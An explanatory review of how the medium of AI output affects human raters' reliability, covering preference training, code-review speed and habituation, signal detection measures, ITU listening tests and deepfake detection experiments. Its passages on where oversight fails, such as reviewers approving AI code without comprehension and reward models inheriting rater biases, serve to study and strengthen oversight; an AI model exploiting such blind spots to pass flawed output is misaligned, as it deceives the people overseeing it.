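# How the medium of an output shapes the reliability of human oversight

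## What raters do with text, images, sound, video and code, and how their errors are measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence depends largely on people judging what AI systems produce. A person picks the better of two chatbot answers, scores how natural a synthetic voice sounds, or checks a program before it enters a company's codebase. A *rater* is anyone who scores, compares or checks outputs, though in software the usual word is reviewer. The *medium* of an output is the form in which it reaches the rater: text, image, audio, video or code. Developers use raters' judgments to train AI systems, measure their quality, and decide whether a particular output may be used. If raters make more errors, tire sooner or are more easily deceived in one medium than in another, human oversight is weaker in that medium.

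### What the judgments are for

*Preference training* trains a model to produce outputs that raters, or a model of raters, score higher. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model until its responses earn high predicted scores. Raters' mistakes can therefore affect the final model. If raters tend to prefer longer answers whatever the content, a known bias with text, the reward model will also score longer answers higher. If raters never notice a certain kind of flaw, the training does not discourage it.

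*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces for collecting feedback from raters. With text, raters have chosen between two answers shown side by side, or ranked four to nine answers from best to worst (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons for training). To judge the movements of simulated agents, raters have watched pairs of short clips and pressed one key for the left clip, another for the right, and others for a tie or "can't tell".

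Researchers also use the same kind of judgment to evaluate finished models. A benchmark for toxicity or safety compares a model's answers with human labels. Korn and Welty (2026) note in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item.

The pressure on raters is easiest to see when they approve work before it is used, because software companies keep records of these approvals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of proposed code changes that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The typical reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without any comment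 roughly doubled. Reviewers who approved without commenting may have read the code carefully or not at all. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and propose requiring developers to explain a sample of their AI-written work to an auditor, unaided, before the work can continue.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to keep human supervision reliable when outputs become too long or too hard for an unaided person to check. Bodkin and colleagues cite two slightly different definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant the problem of making good use of limited human attention, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. Much of the research follows the second definition. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the common set-up as a weaker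 but trusted judge, perhaps a human, evaluating the work of a powerful model that is not yet trusted. Bodkin and colleagues think the first problem will arise sooner, since there can be too much AI output to review long before it is too difficult for experts to judge. The medium of an output affects how much attention it takes to check, and may affect whether a person can recognise what is wrong with it.

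### The five media compared

Text, code and still images are *static media*: they stay in view, and a rater can search them in any order. Audio and video are *sequential media*, which a rater must take in over time at a set pace. Brysbaert (2019) notes in *How many words do we read per minute?* that listeners have little control over the speed of speech and cannot return to an unclear stretch, whereas readers set their own pace and can look back. A rater can replay a recording, but replaying takes time and the rater has to know roughly where to go.

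| Medium | Least time to take in one output | Can the rater search it in any order? | Can two outputs be viewed side by side? | Can the rater test it by running it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Set by reading speed | Yes | Yes | No; factual claims need an outside check |
| Still image | No fixed time: a glance gives the general scene, a small flaw may need a long search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audio | The length of the clip at the chosen playback speed | Only by jumping about and replaying | No; two voices at once mask each other | No |
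| Video | The length of the clip at the chosen playback speed | Partly; a paused frame is a still image, but motion needs playback | Partly; two clips can play together, though the viewer follows one at a time | No |
| Code | Set by reading speed, and much longer if the rater checks the logic | Yes | Yes, though two programs may look alike and behave differently | Yes, if somebody knows what the right result is |

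Some of these entries depend on the design of the task as much as on the medium. Broukhim and colleagues made their listeners play each clip in full the first time, then let them replay it freely. Formal listening tests also have rules about switching between clips. A tool that shows written answers one after the other stops raters from viewing them side by side, which text would otherwise allow.

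The last column shows how code differs from the other media: a reviewer who can't tell from reading a program whether it works can run it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected people's preferences between programs while the code was running. Shi points out that comparing two versions of a program may still be too much for a rater, who has to read both and then run them. Testing also faces what Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, calls the oracle problem. A test shows a fault only if the tester has some way of knowing the correct result, and for a complicated financial spreadsheet, the only source for that number may be the spreadsheet itself. Once a program runs, the rater is often judging a web page or an animation, which they inspect as an image or a video, with the limits of those media.

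### How long inspection takes

Published rates allow a rough comparison of *inspection time*, the time a rater spends, or may spend, on one output. Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, a chatbot's 150-word answer takes about 38 seconds to read. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would take 30 to 51 seconds.

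Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, so the same answer takes 50 to 64 seconds to hear. A rater comparing two answers of this length needs 100 to 129 seconds to hear each once, or about 76 seconds to read both. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, participants compared pairs of chatbot answers in either audio or text. Trials averaged 136 seconds with audio and 79 with text. The answers varied in length and each trial included the earlier conversation as text, so only the ratio of these times is worth comparing with the estimates above. That ratio is 1.7, at the top of the 1.3 to 1.7 range that the reading and speaking rates imply.

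Speech is slow mainly because people record it slowly. *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites several studies in which listeners still understood speech well at up to 275 words a minute. At that speed, the 150-word answer would take 33 seconds, less time than the average reader needs. But Brysbaert cites one experiment in which comprehension of a formal lecture fell with any compression of the recording. And at nearly double speed, a rater can hardly judge whether a voice sounds natural.

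A rater needs twenty minutes to watch a pair of ten-minute videos at normal speed, and skipping leaves part of the output unseen.

The figures for code are on a different scale. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other, whose developers had reviewed their own work. They found that reviewers who covered 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in the code, and they recommend that pace, at which 400 lines take at least two hours. At Panko's range of 100 to 200 lines an hour, 400 lines take two to four hours. A trade article on CM Crossroads, a site for software developers, puts the fastest useful pace at 400 to 500 lines an hour, or 48 to 60 minutes for 400 lines.

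Reviewers find fewer defects when they read code faster. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that in one organisation, developers who reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues who inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Speed cannot explain the whole gap, because the colleagues were also checking code they hadn't written. But Panko reports a similar decline in inspection data that Russell published in 1991, where the rate at which inspectors detected errors fell by 78% as their speed rose from 150 to 750 lines an hour.

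The 38 seconds is the time to take in an answer and the two hours is the time to check a program, so they don't show that code takes some two hundred times as long as text. Inspecting text for defects is also slow. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best rate for inspecting documents at about one 300-word page an hour, so the chatbot's answer would need half an hour. NASA's software inspection standard (2013) suggests starting at no more than 15 pages an hour for software requirements and 10 for source code. With pages of the same size, the answer would take at least two minutes. The large gap between the two sources is not surprising, since an inspection rate is a rule of practice that depends on how dense the material is and how serious a missed defect would be. A clip's playing time doesn't depend on either, but checking a clip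 may take much longer than playing it if the rater has to stop and look into what the speaker claims.

### Three ways to miss a flaw

Suppose an AI system makes a ten-minute video on how to wire a plug, and in the third minute a hand attaches a wire to the wrong terminal. A rater approves the video. She may not have seen the error, because she was watching the presenter's face or the shot was too short. She may have noticed it but forgotten it by the time the rating form appeared seven minutes later. Or she may have seen clearly which wire went where but not known that it was wrong.

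A rater's approval looks the same whether they did not perceive a flaw, forgot it or lacked the knowledge to recognize it, but each failure needs a different remedy. Slower playback, a larger picture or a second viewing helps a rater who did not perceive the flaw. Notes, or a rating form that stays open during playback, help one who forgets. A rater who lacks the knowledge needs training, an expert or a test of the object shown, such as a plug. To find out which failure occurred, an experimenter needs to ask more than whether the output is acceptable. For instance, the experimenter could let the rater press a button when something seems wrong, ask again at the end, and then ask what the error would cause.

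Error counts from code inspection rarely show why reviewers missed a defect. In the laboratory experiments that Panko reviews, individuals usually caught 40% or fewer of the defects in a program. In one, by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals found 23% of the planted errors and the average team of three found 44%. Forgetting ought to matter less than it does with a recording, because code stays on the screen, but the figures do not separate lines that nobody looked at from lines that somebody read and misunderstood. Omissions are even harder to classify. If a budget spreadsheet lacks a row for one of the company's main costs, there is nothing on the screen to see, and only a person who knows what ought to be there can notice the gap.

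### Measuring errors when the right answer is known

The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of judgments that are correct. Accuracy can be misleading when flaws are rare. If ten outputs in a thousand are flawed, a rater who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time. For oversight, a more useful measure is often *false acceptance*, the share of flawed outputs that the rater approves, which is 100% in this example.

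A rater can also lower false acceptance simply by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions on uncertain evidence, deals with this. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, observed accuracy mixes how well a person can tell two states of the world apart with how cautiously that person sets the threshold for responding. The theory separates the two with a pair of rates. Let a *hit* be a flawed output that the rater flags, and a *false alarm* a sound output that the rater flags, so that false acceptance is one minus the hit rate. *Sensitivity* is then

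d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A d' of zero means the rater cannot tell flawed from sound at all. *Response bias*, the leaning towards one answer whatever the item, is

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

and with flaws as the thing to detect, a positive c means a leaning towards approval.

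Two hypothetical raters each see 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs. The first flags 84 of the flawed outputs and 16 of the sound ones, which gives her an accuracy of 84%, a d' of 1.99 and a c of zero. The second flags 50 flawed outputs and only 2 sound ones. His accuracy is 74%, and he misses half of the flawed outputs, while she misses 16%. But his d' is 2.05, so he tells flawed outputs from sound ones as well as she does. They differ in c, which reflects the threshold for raising a flag and is about 1 for him. He needs a lower threshold, rather than better equipment or more time.

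A hit rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so researchers adjust such rates slightly before calculating. The formula also changes with the task, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the calculations for three common tasks. The formula above is for items that a rater judges one at a time, which a University of Birmingham handout calls "yes-no" trials. When the rater sees one flawed and one sound output together and picks the flawed one, an unbiased rater's d' is √2 times z(proportion correct). Because a pair gives the rater more information, an accuracy of 84% then corresponds to a d' of 1.41 instead of 1.99, so percentages from the two designs are not interchangeable.

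Approval rates alone are weak evidence of reviewers' sensitivity or bias. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The reviewers' bias may have shifted towards approval, their sensitivity may have dropped because they looked less closely, or the agents' code may have improved. The paper favours habituation, and argues that the work had not become easier because the typical size of a change stayed flat. That is reasonable evidence, but size is only a rough measure of difficulty and doesn't measure quality. Telling these explanations apart would require a set of changes already known to be good or bad.

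### Measuring agreement when it is not

Many judgments, such as which of two condolence messages is better, have no answer key. Researchers measure *inter-rater reliability* instead, which is how far raters agree with one another. The raw percentage of agreement is a poor guide because two raters who each approve 95% of outputs at random will agree about 90% of the time. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends statistics that correct for chance.

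For scores on a scale, a common statistic is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from the items and not from the raters or from chance:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

This is the reliability of one rater's score. Averaging over several raters cancels part of the noise, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one rater has reliability r, the mean of k raters has reliability

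k·r / (1 + (k−1)·r)

If a single rater's reliability (r) is 0.3, roughly what Broukhim and colleagues found for both text and speech, three raters together reach 0.56, five reach 0.68, nine reach 0.79 and 21 reach 0.9. Korn and Welty simulated thousands of ways of dividing a rating budget between items and raters, and also found that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. For checking only whether a model matches the majority label, however, they found that spending on more items helps more than spending on more raters.

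Spearman-Brown assumes that raters' errors are independent and so cancel when averaged, but errors that raters share do not cancel. If everyone misses the same faint distortion in a recording, the scores will agree closely and the average of a hundred raters will be as wrong as one rater's score. A high ICC therefore does not show that the ratings are correct.

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), two panels of people rated the same summaries, and each panel's average ratings were reliable by the usual standard (0.79 and 0.83). An AI system that scored the same summaries looked strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. The result comes from a single dataset and does not show which panel was right, if either was. Low agreement between raters is also ambiguous, since people may differ in taste without anyone being mistaken. So if raters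 of one medium agree more than raters of another, they do not necessarily see more of the flaws.

### Three views of the medium

Research on perception, listening tests, annotation and code review suggests three views of how far the medium matters. This grouping is only a way to bring together findings from largely separate literatures, whose researchers do not present themselves as rival schools. The first view is that sound and video strain the rater's memory, because they play at a pace the rater does not set and are gone by the time the rater judges them. The second is that sound and video help the rater, because tone, timing and movement are evidence that a transcript or a still image leaves out. The third is that the medium matters less than the property the rater has to check, so a subtle error of logic is hard to find in any medium and an obvious one is easy to find.

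## The view that sound and video strain the rater's memory

A rater cannot take in two recordings at once, so she has to compare what she is hearing with what she remembers. On the view that sound and video strain memory, this makes judgments of them less reliable. The best support for this view comes from the engineers who standardised listening tests. Many of their rules keep the time between two sounds as short as possible.

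### How long listeners can hold the detail of a sound

Psychologists distinguish *auditory sensory memory*, a detailed, passive store of what a person has just heard, from *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at once. Nees (2016), in *Have We Forgotten Auditory Sensory Memory?*, collected published estimates of how long the sensory store lasts. They range from two seconds or less to 60 seconds, too widely to rely on any single figure, but experimenters have measured how quickly people get worse at comparing two sounds as the time between them grows.

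Bigelow and Poremba (2014), in *Achilles' Ear?*, had 54 students judge whether two stimuli presented 1 to 32 seconds apart were the same or different. The stimuli were tones of 1,000 and 1,018 hertz, two shades of red, or two vibrations felt through a metal bar. The experimenters chose pairs that people could tell apart about 90% of the time after one second, so that differences between the senses at longer gaps would come from memory. Up to four seconds, the students did equally well with all three. From eight seconds on, they did worse with tones, and at 32 seconds they were right 61.8% of the time with tones and 78.3% with colours, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

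In a second experiment, people studied 60 everyday sounds, such as a dog barking, and 60 silent video clips, all five seconds long. They recognised 88.6% of sounds and 96.7% of videos accurately when tested straight afterwards. After a week, accuracy was 76.3% for sounds and 79.9% for videos, a difference that could be due to chance. *A Functional MRI Paradigm for Efficient Mapping of Memory Encoding* reports a similar advantage for pictures over sounds, with sensitivity (d') of 1.48 for pictures and 0.99 for sounds.

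Visscher, Kaplan and colleagues (2007), in *Auditory Short-Term Memory Behaves Like Visual Short-Term Memory*, found no such disadvantage. They used rippling sounds and striped patterns that the early stages of hearing and vision process in similar ways, and set the difficulty separately for each person and each sense. Over gaps of up to 9.7 seconds, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points, and by about as much for sounds as for patterns. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the longest gap Visscher and colleagues tested was close to the one at which Bigelow and Poremba's students began to do worse with tones. Still, older studies may have found auditory memory weaker partly because the sounds they used were harder to tell apart.

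What happens to a sound during the gap matters for how a test should work. It could blur gradually, or it could vanish and leave the listener guessing. Mathias, Varghese and colleagues (2021), in *Gradual decay and sudden death of short-term memory for pitch*, separated the two by asking 11 amateur musicians which of two short tones was higher, after silences of 0.5, 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They modelled the probability of answering "the second" as

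p = g·a + (1 − g)·Φ((Δ − b) / n)

where g is the probability of a pure guess, a the chance that a guess is "the second", Δ the difference in pitch (second tone minus first), b the listener's bias, n the noise in the comparison, and Φ the cumulative normal curve. Suppose there is no bias or guessing, and the second tone is higher by exactly n. The listener is right 84% of the time. If the noise doubles, that falls to 69%. For a difference four times as large, doubling the noise only lowers accuracy from nearly 100% to 98%. Guessing has a different pattern, because a listener who guesses on a fifth of trials makes errors on a tenth of even the easiest pairs.

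The noise grew with every increase in the gap, starting from half a second. Guessing rose only at the longer gaps, after an unexplained dip at two seconds. Mathias and colleagues contrast this with Zhang and Luck (2009), who found that memories of colours and shapes lost little precision over ten seconds but became more likely to disappear entirely. If memories of sounds blur, as these results suggest, a short delay most impairs a rater's judgement when the rater is listening for a small flaw.

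Mercer and McKeown (2014), in *Decay uncovered in nonverbal short-term memory*, tested whether listeners do worse after a long silence because they stop paying attention. They played a warning tone just before the second sound to six listeners who were comparing subtle differences in timbre. The listeners did worse after 30 seconds than after 1.2, and the warning made no reliable difference. Four others heard a burst of noise right after the first sound, meant to wipe out the sensory trace, and they also did worse after 32 seconds than after two. The groups were very small, but each person completed at least 60 trials in every condition, and the decline appeared in nearly every individual comparison.

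All of this evidence concerns memory for acoustic detail. For words, Bigelow and Poremba note that people who recall a list immediately tend to do better if they heard it than if they read it. Relying on auditory memory is therefore less of a problem for a rater checking what a voice said than for one checking whether it crackled. The evidence also applies poorly to video. Silent clips did well in Bigelow and Poremba's experiment, and *Long-term memory representations for audio-visual scenes* cites experiments in which people recognised moving clips more accurately than stills. If video strains raters, the more likely cause is its pace, since a detail may be gone before the viewer has looked at it.

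Hearing has one advantage over sight when the interval is short. *Bimodal Presentation Speeds up Auditory Processing and Slows Down Visual Processing* cites estimates that the raw memory trace of a sound usually lasts two to five seconds and that of an image only a few hundred milliseconds. A rater seldom needs the trace of a still image because she can look at the image again. When she compares two sounds, she needs the trace of the first and can use it if the second follows soon enough.

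### BS.1116: listening for very small flaws

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes standards for telephony and broadcasting. ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), better known as BS.1116-3, sets out listening tests for flaws so slight that people would miss them in a casual test. Researchers typically use it to check whether a new way of compressing music audibly damages the sound.

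Listeners first train, preferably in groups of about three so they can point out faults to one another. In training for the most sensitive tests, they hear all the material they will later grade. They then work alone. In each trial, a listener has three versions of the same excerpt, labelled A, B and C. A is the original recording, which ITU calls the reference. One of B and C is also the original, and the other is the processed version. Their order is random, and neither the listener nor the experimenter knows it. The listener grades both B and C against A, from 5.0 for an imperceptible difference down to 1.0 for a very annoying one.

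The three versions play in sync, so the listener can switch between them at any moment and the music continues from the same point. Each switch takes about 40 milliseconds because an abrupt cut could produce a click. ITU explains that medium- and long-term memory for sound is "unreliable", so the test should depend on short-term memory alone. Listeners can repeat the excerpt until they have decided, and ITU prefers controls that they can use with their eyes closed.

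The hidden copy of the original protects against listeners who imagine flaws or guess. A listener who marks down the copy as often as the processed version can't hear the difference, even if she grades confidently. The ITU allows experimenters to drop listeners who fail in this way, but says that dropping people because their grades differ from the average is "never justifiable". This distinction makes sense because the one listener who disagrees may be the only one who heard the fault.

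The ITU recommends sessions of no more than 20 to 30 minutes and 10 to 15 trials, with a rest at least as long as the session between them. The limit guards against fatigue, which the ITU thinks could seriously damage the validity of the grades. It cites "experience" rather than an experiment for the number of trials, so the figures are better evidence of what careful practitioners do than of when listeners' grades become unreliable.

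Other ITU rules simplify the rater's task. The ITU prefers tests without pictures, unless the relation between sound and picture matters, and warns that asking several questions about one excerpt may make all the answers unreliable. It also calls for expert listeners only. Twenty are often enough if the test is tightly controlled, but strictly the result holds only for those twenty and is little evidence of what the public would notice.

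### MUSHRA: comparing larger flaws

BS.1116 works less well when every version is plainly worse than the original. Listeners who compare each system only with the original may give two systems the same poor grade and never notice that one is better. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (BS.1534-3, 2015) addresses this by putting all the versions on one screen. In this method, called MUSHRA ("multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"), the listener switches freely between versions and scores each from 0 to 100, on a scale that ITU also uses for television pictures.

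A test of eight systems has 12 buttons. One plays the original, labelled as such. The other 11 play the eight systems, a hidden copy of the original and two *anchors*, which are deliberately damaged copies. The low anchor has no sound above 3.5 kilohertz, so it sounds roughly like an old telephone line, and the middle anchor has none above 7 kilohertz. Without anchors, a listener who hears only good systems may give the worst of them a very low score. The ITU recommends no more than 12 versions in a trial, not counting the labelled original.

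ITU recommends clips of about ten seconds, and preferably no more than 12. Short clips tire listeners less and let them compare a larger part of the recording. ITU also says that when clips are too long, primacy and recency effects drive the scores, meaning that listeners give extra weight to what they heard first and last. Their scores may also reflect whichever short stretch they chose to replay. A single score for a long recording may therefore describe only parts of it. Visscher and colleagues saw a recency effect in a much simpler task, where people recognised the last of four sounds more often than the earlier ones, but they found much the same with visual patterns. ITU allows longer clips where the test needs them, for instance to follow a sound that moves slowly around the listener, but asks experimenters to justify the length in their report.

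MUSHRA's rules exclude any listener who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the clips, because that person can't reliably recognise the undamaged sound. They also exclude anyone who scores the middle anchor above 90 on more than 15% of the clips, because that person is missing obvious damage. If more than a quarter of listeners score the middle anchor above 90 on a particular clip, the damage in that clip was probably hard to hear, and the ITU doesn't count those scores against them.

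ITU also says the scores should ideally range between 20 and 80. If most versions score between 80 and 100, the results may be invalid, perhaps because the listeners lack experience or the clips are too easy. A listener's score for one system also depends partly on the other systems in the trial.

### The mean opinion score

The most common test of synthetic speech is much simpler. A listener hears one clip and grades it from 1 to 5, and the average of the listeners' grades is the *mean opinion score*. The method comes from P.800, the ITU's standard for telephone quality. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) describes a recent version in which at least 12 and preferably 16 native speakers grade 50 sentences for naturalness. They are told to ignore mispronunciations and errors of content.

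| | BS.1116 | MUSHRA | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions in one trial | The original, a hidden copy and one processed version | The original and up to 12 others, including a hidden copy and two anchors | One |
| Scale | 1.0 (very annoying) to 5.0 (imperceptible) | 0 to 100, in five bands from bad to excellent | 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) |
| Listeners | Experts | Experienced listeners | Often untrained |
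| What the listener compares a version with | The original, heard a moment ago | The original and the rival versions, heard a moment ago | A remembered or imagined standard |

The last row explains much of the trouble with mean opinion scores. A listener with nothing to replay has to rely on her own idea of "excellent", and what she has recently heard shapes that idea. Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, list the known problems. One is *range-equalizing bias*, the tendency to spread grades over the whole scale however narrow the range of quality in the test, so that a good system gets a lower grade when the other systems are better. Another is that people's expectations rise as they get used to better synthetic voices. MUSHRA eases the load on memory but doesn't remove range-equalizing bias, because its listeners also compare each system with its rivals.

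Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, tell reviewers of research papers that mean opinion scores from separate tests cannot be meaningfully compared. They also say there is abundant evidence that the basic test, on isolated sentences, has become saturated. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating synthetic speech, also argues that as voices improve, their scores cluster at the top of the scale and no longer separate good systems from one another. A listener who hears a small difference has little way to show it on a five-point scale with no reference.

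### When there is no original to compare with

Both ITU methods assume that the original recording is the best possible version. That is reasonable for a *codec*, a program that compresses sound and reconstructs it, because the goal is to reproduce the original. But a text-to-speech system starts from text, which a speaker could read aloud well in many ways. Researchers usually use a recording of a person reading the same sentence as the reference, and with current systems this can mislead listeners.

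In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) collected 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners, who judged three text-to-speech systems in Hindi or Tamil. In the standard MUSHRA test, the best Tamil system averaged 71 and the human recording 85. But when 15 other listeners compared the two directly, without knowing which was which, they preferred the synthetic voice slightly, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to +3. In Hindi, the best system scored 68 and the recording 84, but listeners who compared them directly rated them almost equal.

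Varadhan and colleagues call the cause *reference-matching bias*. Listeners who know which clip is the reference score the others by how closely they resemble it, and mark down a good reading that has a different intonation. The anchor in the Hindi test supports this explanation. It was a copy of the human recording with degraded sound but the same rhythm and intonation, and it averaged 71, above all three synthetic voices. For the Tamil test, the researchers built a much worse anchor, with mispronounced and skipped words. It scored 20, but the gap between the best system and the recording remained.

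In a variant of the test, new groups of listeners heard the human recording only as an unlabelled clip among the others. The gap fell from 14 points to 2 in Tamil and from 17 to 8 in Hindi. The Hindi gap narrowed almost entirely because listeners scored the human recording lower without the label, while the best system gained only one point.

The rule for excluding listeners is also flawed here. It discards people who often score the hidden original recording below 90, but a listener may do so because they hear that a synthetic voice is better than the recording. When Varadhan and colleagues applied stricter versions of the rule, the order of the systems stayed the same, but the recording's score rose and the systems' scores fell.

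In a further variant, 20 listeners in each language filled in a scoresheet. They counted mispronunciations, unnatural pauses and skipped words, rated qualities such as liveliness, and used a formula to combine these into a score. The spread of the scores fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. Some of that drop is expected when everyone uses the same formula, and closer agreement doesn't show that the listeners were right. But a scoresheet lets listeners write a flaw down when they hear it.

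Other researchers drop the parts of MUSHRA that don't fit their material, and lose the protection those parts provide. *SAM Audio* (2025) describes a system that extracts one chosen sound from a mixed recording. Its developers often had no trustworthy clean version to use as the reference, so they rejected MUSHRA and had listeners compare outputs side by side. *Efficient Audio Enhancement with a Differentiable Psychoacoustic Loss* (2026) removed the hidden reference and kept one anchor to reduce listener fatigue. This also removed the standard way of identifying listeners who can't hear the difference. Cooper and colleagues say that no true MUSHRA test exists for text-to-speech, because there are no suitable anchors.

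*Ready to Speak* (2026) extends the method from sound quality to the wording of a chatbot's spoken answers. Every clip uses the same synthetic voice, and the reference is a "gold" answer to the question. The instructions tell listeners that this is the best answer and that they should score its hidden copy near 100. A high score for the copy therefore shows that a listener recognised the clip and followed the instructions, but it cannot show that the gold answer was the best one.

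Lechler and Balić point out that generative systems can produce clear, human-sounding speech that differs from the input in unacceptable ways, such as a changed speech sound or a different voice. A listener who rates the output without a reference has no reason to object to these changes. Better memory would not help her, because she never heard the original speech.

### How far procedure can make up for weak memory

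Defenders of listening tests can reply that memory is a problem only in badly designed tests. If listeners remember sounds as well as colours over gaps of a few seconds, and switching between sounds takes 40 milliseconds, the gap is far too short to strain their memory.

Results from short clips support this view. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025) had untrained people recruited online rate four speech codecs in a MUSHRA test. To reduce the load on memory and attention, they used 40 clips averaging 6.4 seconds, and they advise against more than six versions per trial. They also replaced the muffled anchor with heavily compressed speech, after pilot participants found it hard to weigh muffling against the codecs' different distortions. Scores from people recruited through Prolific correlated at 0.95 with those of expert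 listeners. On Amazon's MTurk the correlation was about 0.9, but scores bunched towards the top. Two MTurk runs, months apart, correlated at 0.99, so the listeners were highly consistent in a bias that the experts did not share.

Varadhan and colleagues checked whether a crowded screen overloads listeners. In a test with seven versions, they entered the same system twice under different labels, and listeners scored the two copies 69.0 and 68.5.

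Lechler and Balić asked how much of the side-by-side comparison listeners need. Each trial in their method, MUSHRA-1S, contains one system, a fixed anchor and the original recording. They compared it with standard MUSHRA and the five-point test on 100 speech recordings. With four codecs of medium to high quality, average scores from MUSHRA-1S came within 0.53 points of standard MUSHRA, and both methods separated two codecs that listeners using the five-point scale could not. With four better codecs and a good anchor, the five-point test could not distinguish any neighbouring codecs. MUSHRA-1S agreed less closely with standard MUSHRA when the anchor was poorer. One codec then scored below another in MUSHRA-1S but not in standard MUSHRA. The researchers found the same difference when they repeated the test and could not explain it.

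These results suggest that a listener doesn't need to hear every competing output if she can replay a good example and a bad one instead of remembering them. But they don't isolate the effect of memory, because MUSHRA-1S also has a finer scale than the five-point test.

The reply is convincing for a few seconds of sound, but most speech that people need to check is longer. A 150-word chatbot answer takes about a minute to speak, five or six times the length ITU recommends for a clip. A rater who compares two such answers does so under conditions in which ITU expects the beginning and the end to count for too much. Cutting the answers into short clips would change what the rater is judging. Varadhan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Clark and colleagues, in which listeners judging isolated sentences gave different results from listeners judging whole paragraphs.

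An hour of speech contains 360 ten-second clips. One listener would need 24 to 36 sessions, with a rest after each, to grade them all at the ITU's pace for small flaws. Every clip could earn full marks and the recording could still be bad, because the narrator's accent may drift, a name may be pronounced differently in the first and last chapters, or the speaker may contradict a claim from forty minutes earlier. Instant switching would help a listener compare the two passages, but only once she remembered enough of the first to suspect a problem.

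## The view that sound and moving pictures give raters more evidence

On this view, a richer medium is easier to judge because flaws can show in more places. A transcript is easier to search than a recording, but it omits tone of voice, breathing, timing and lip movements. A sentence that reads well may sound wrong, and lips that stay apart on a "b" reveal a fake video even if the words are plausible.

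However, a well-known idea in communication research is that people tend to trust sound and video more than text because they resemble the real world more closely. This tendency is called the *realism heuristic*. If people follow it, a false speech should fool more of them as a video than as a transcript.

The two ideas are compatible because extra cues would raise raters' sensitivity (d'), while the realism heuristic would shift their response bias (c) towards "authentic". An experimenter can separate these effects only by showing people genuine items as well as false ones. Studies of *deepfakes* (recordings or images made or altered with AI to seem genuine) usually do this, and the experimenters know which items are genuine.

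### Five experiments with presidential speeches

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. The main material was 32 short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, averaging 21 seconds. Half were genuine. For the rest, the researchers wrote a script, had professional actors imitate the president, and used a lip-syncing program to fit real footage to the actor's words. Some speeches agreed with the politician's known views and others contradicted them, so the content alone was a poor clue.

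In the first experiment, the researchers made seven versions of each speech: a transcript, plus audio, silent video and video with sound, each with and without subtitles. A website showed 501 people randomly chosen versions. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake, and learned after every answer whether they were right. Accuracy was 57% for transcripts, 64% for silent video, 81% for audio and 86% for video with sound. Subtitles raised accuracy for silent video to 69% but made almost no difference to video with sound. Because the versions were chosen at random, the differences must come from the medium and not from the speeches. Another 41,313 people who found the website on their own did worse with transcripts (43%), but also did best with video and sound (83%).

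The benefit of sound depended on how convincing the fake voice was. In the second experiment, 302 people judged videos with sound, including improved fakes in two versions, one with an actor's voice and one with synthetic speech imitating the president. They caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with synthetic speech. Accuracy for audio in the first experiment was therefore probably high partly because the actors didn't quite sound like the president.

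The third experiment, with 1,006 people, used only the synthetic voices. Accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 62% for silent video with subtitles, 65% for audio and 74% for video with sound. Audio's advantage over transcripts had shrunk from about 24 percentage points to 7, while video with sound kept a 16-point advantage. In the group where one speech in five was fake, people identified fakes 27 points more often in video with sound than in transcripts, and accepted genuine speeches 12 points more often. Greater suspicion of video alone would have made people accept fewer genuine speeches, so the two gains together show that people were better at telling real speeches from fake ones.

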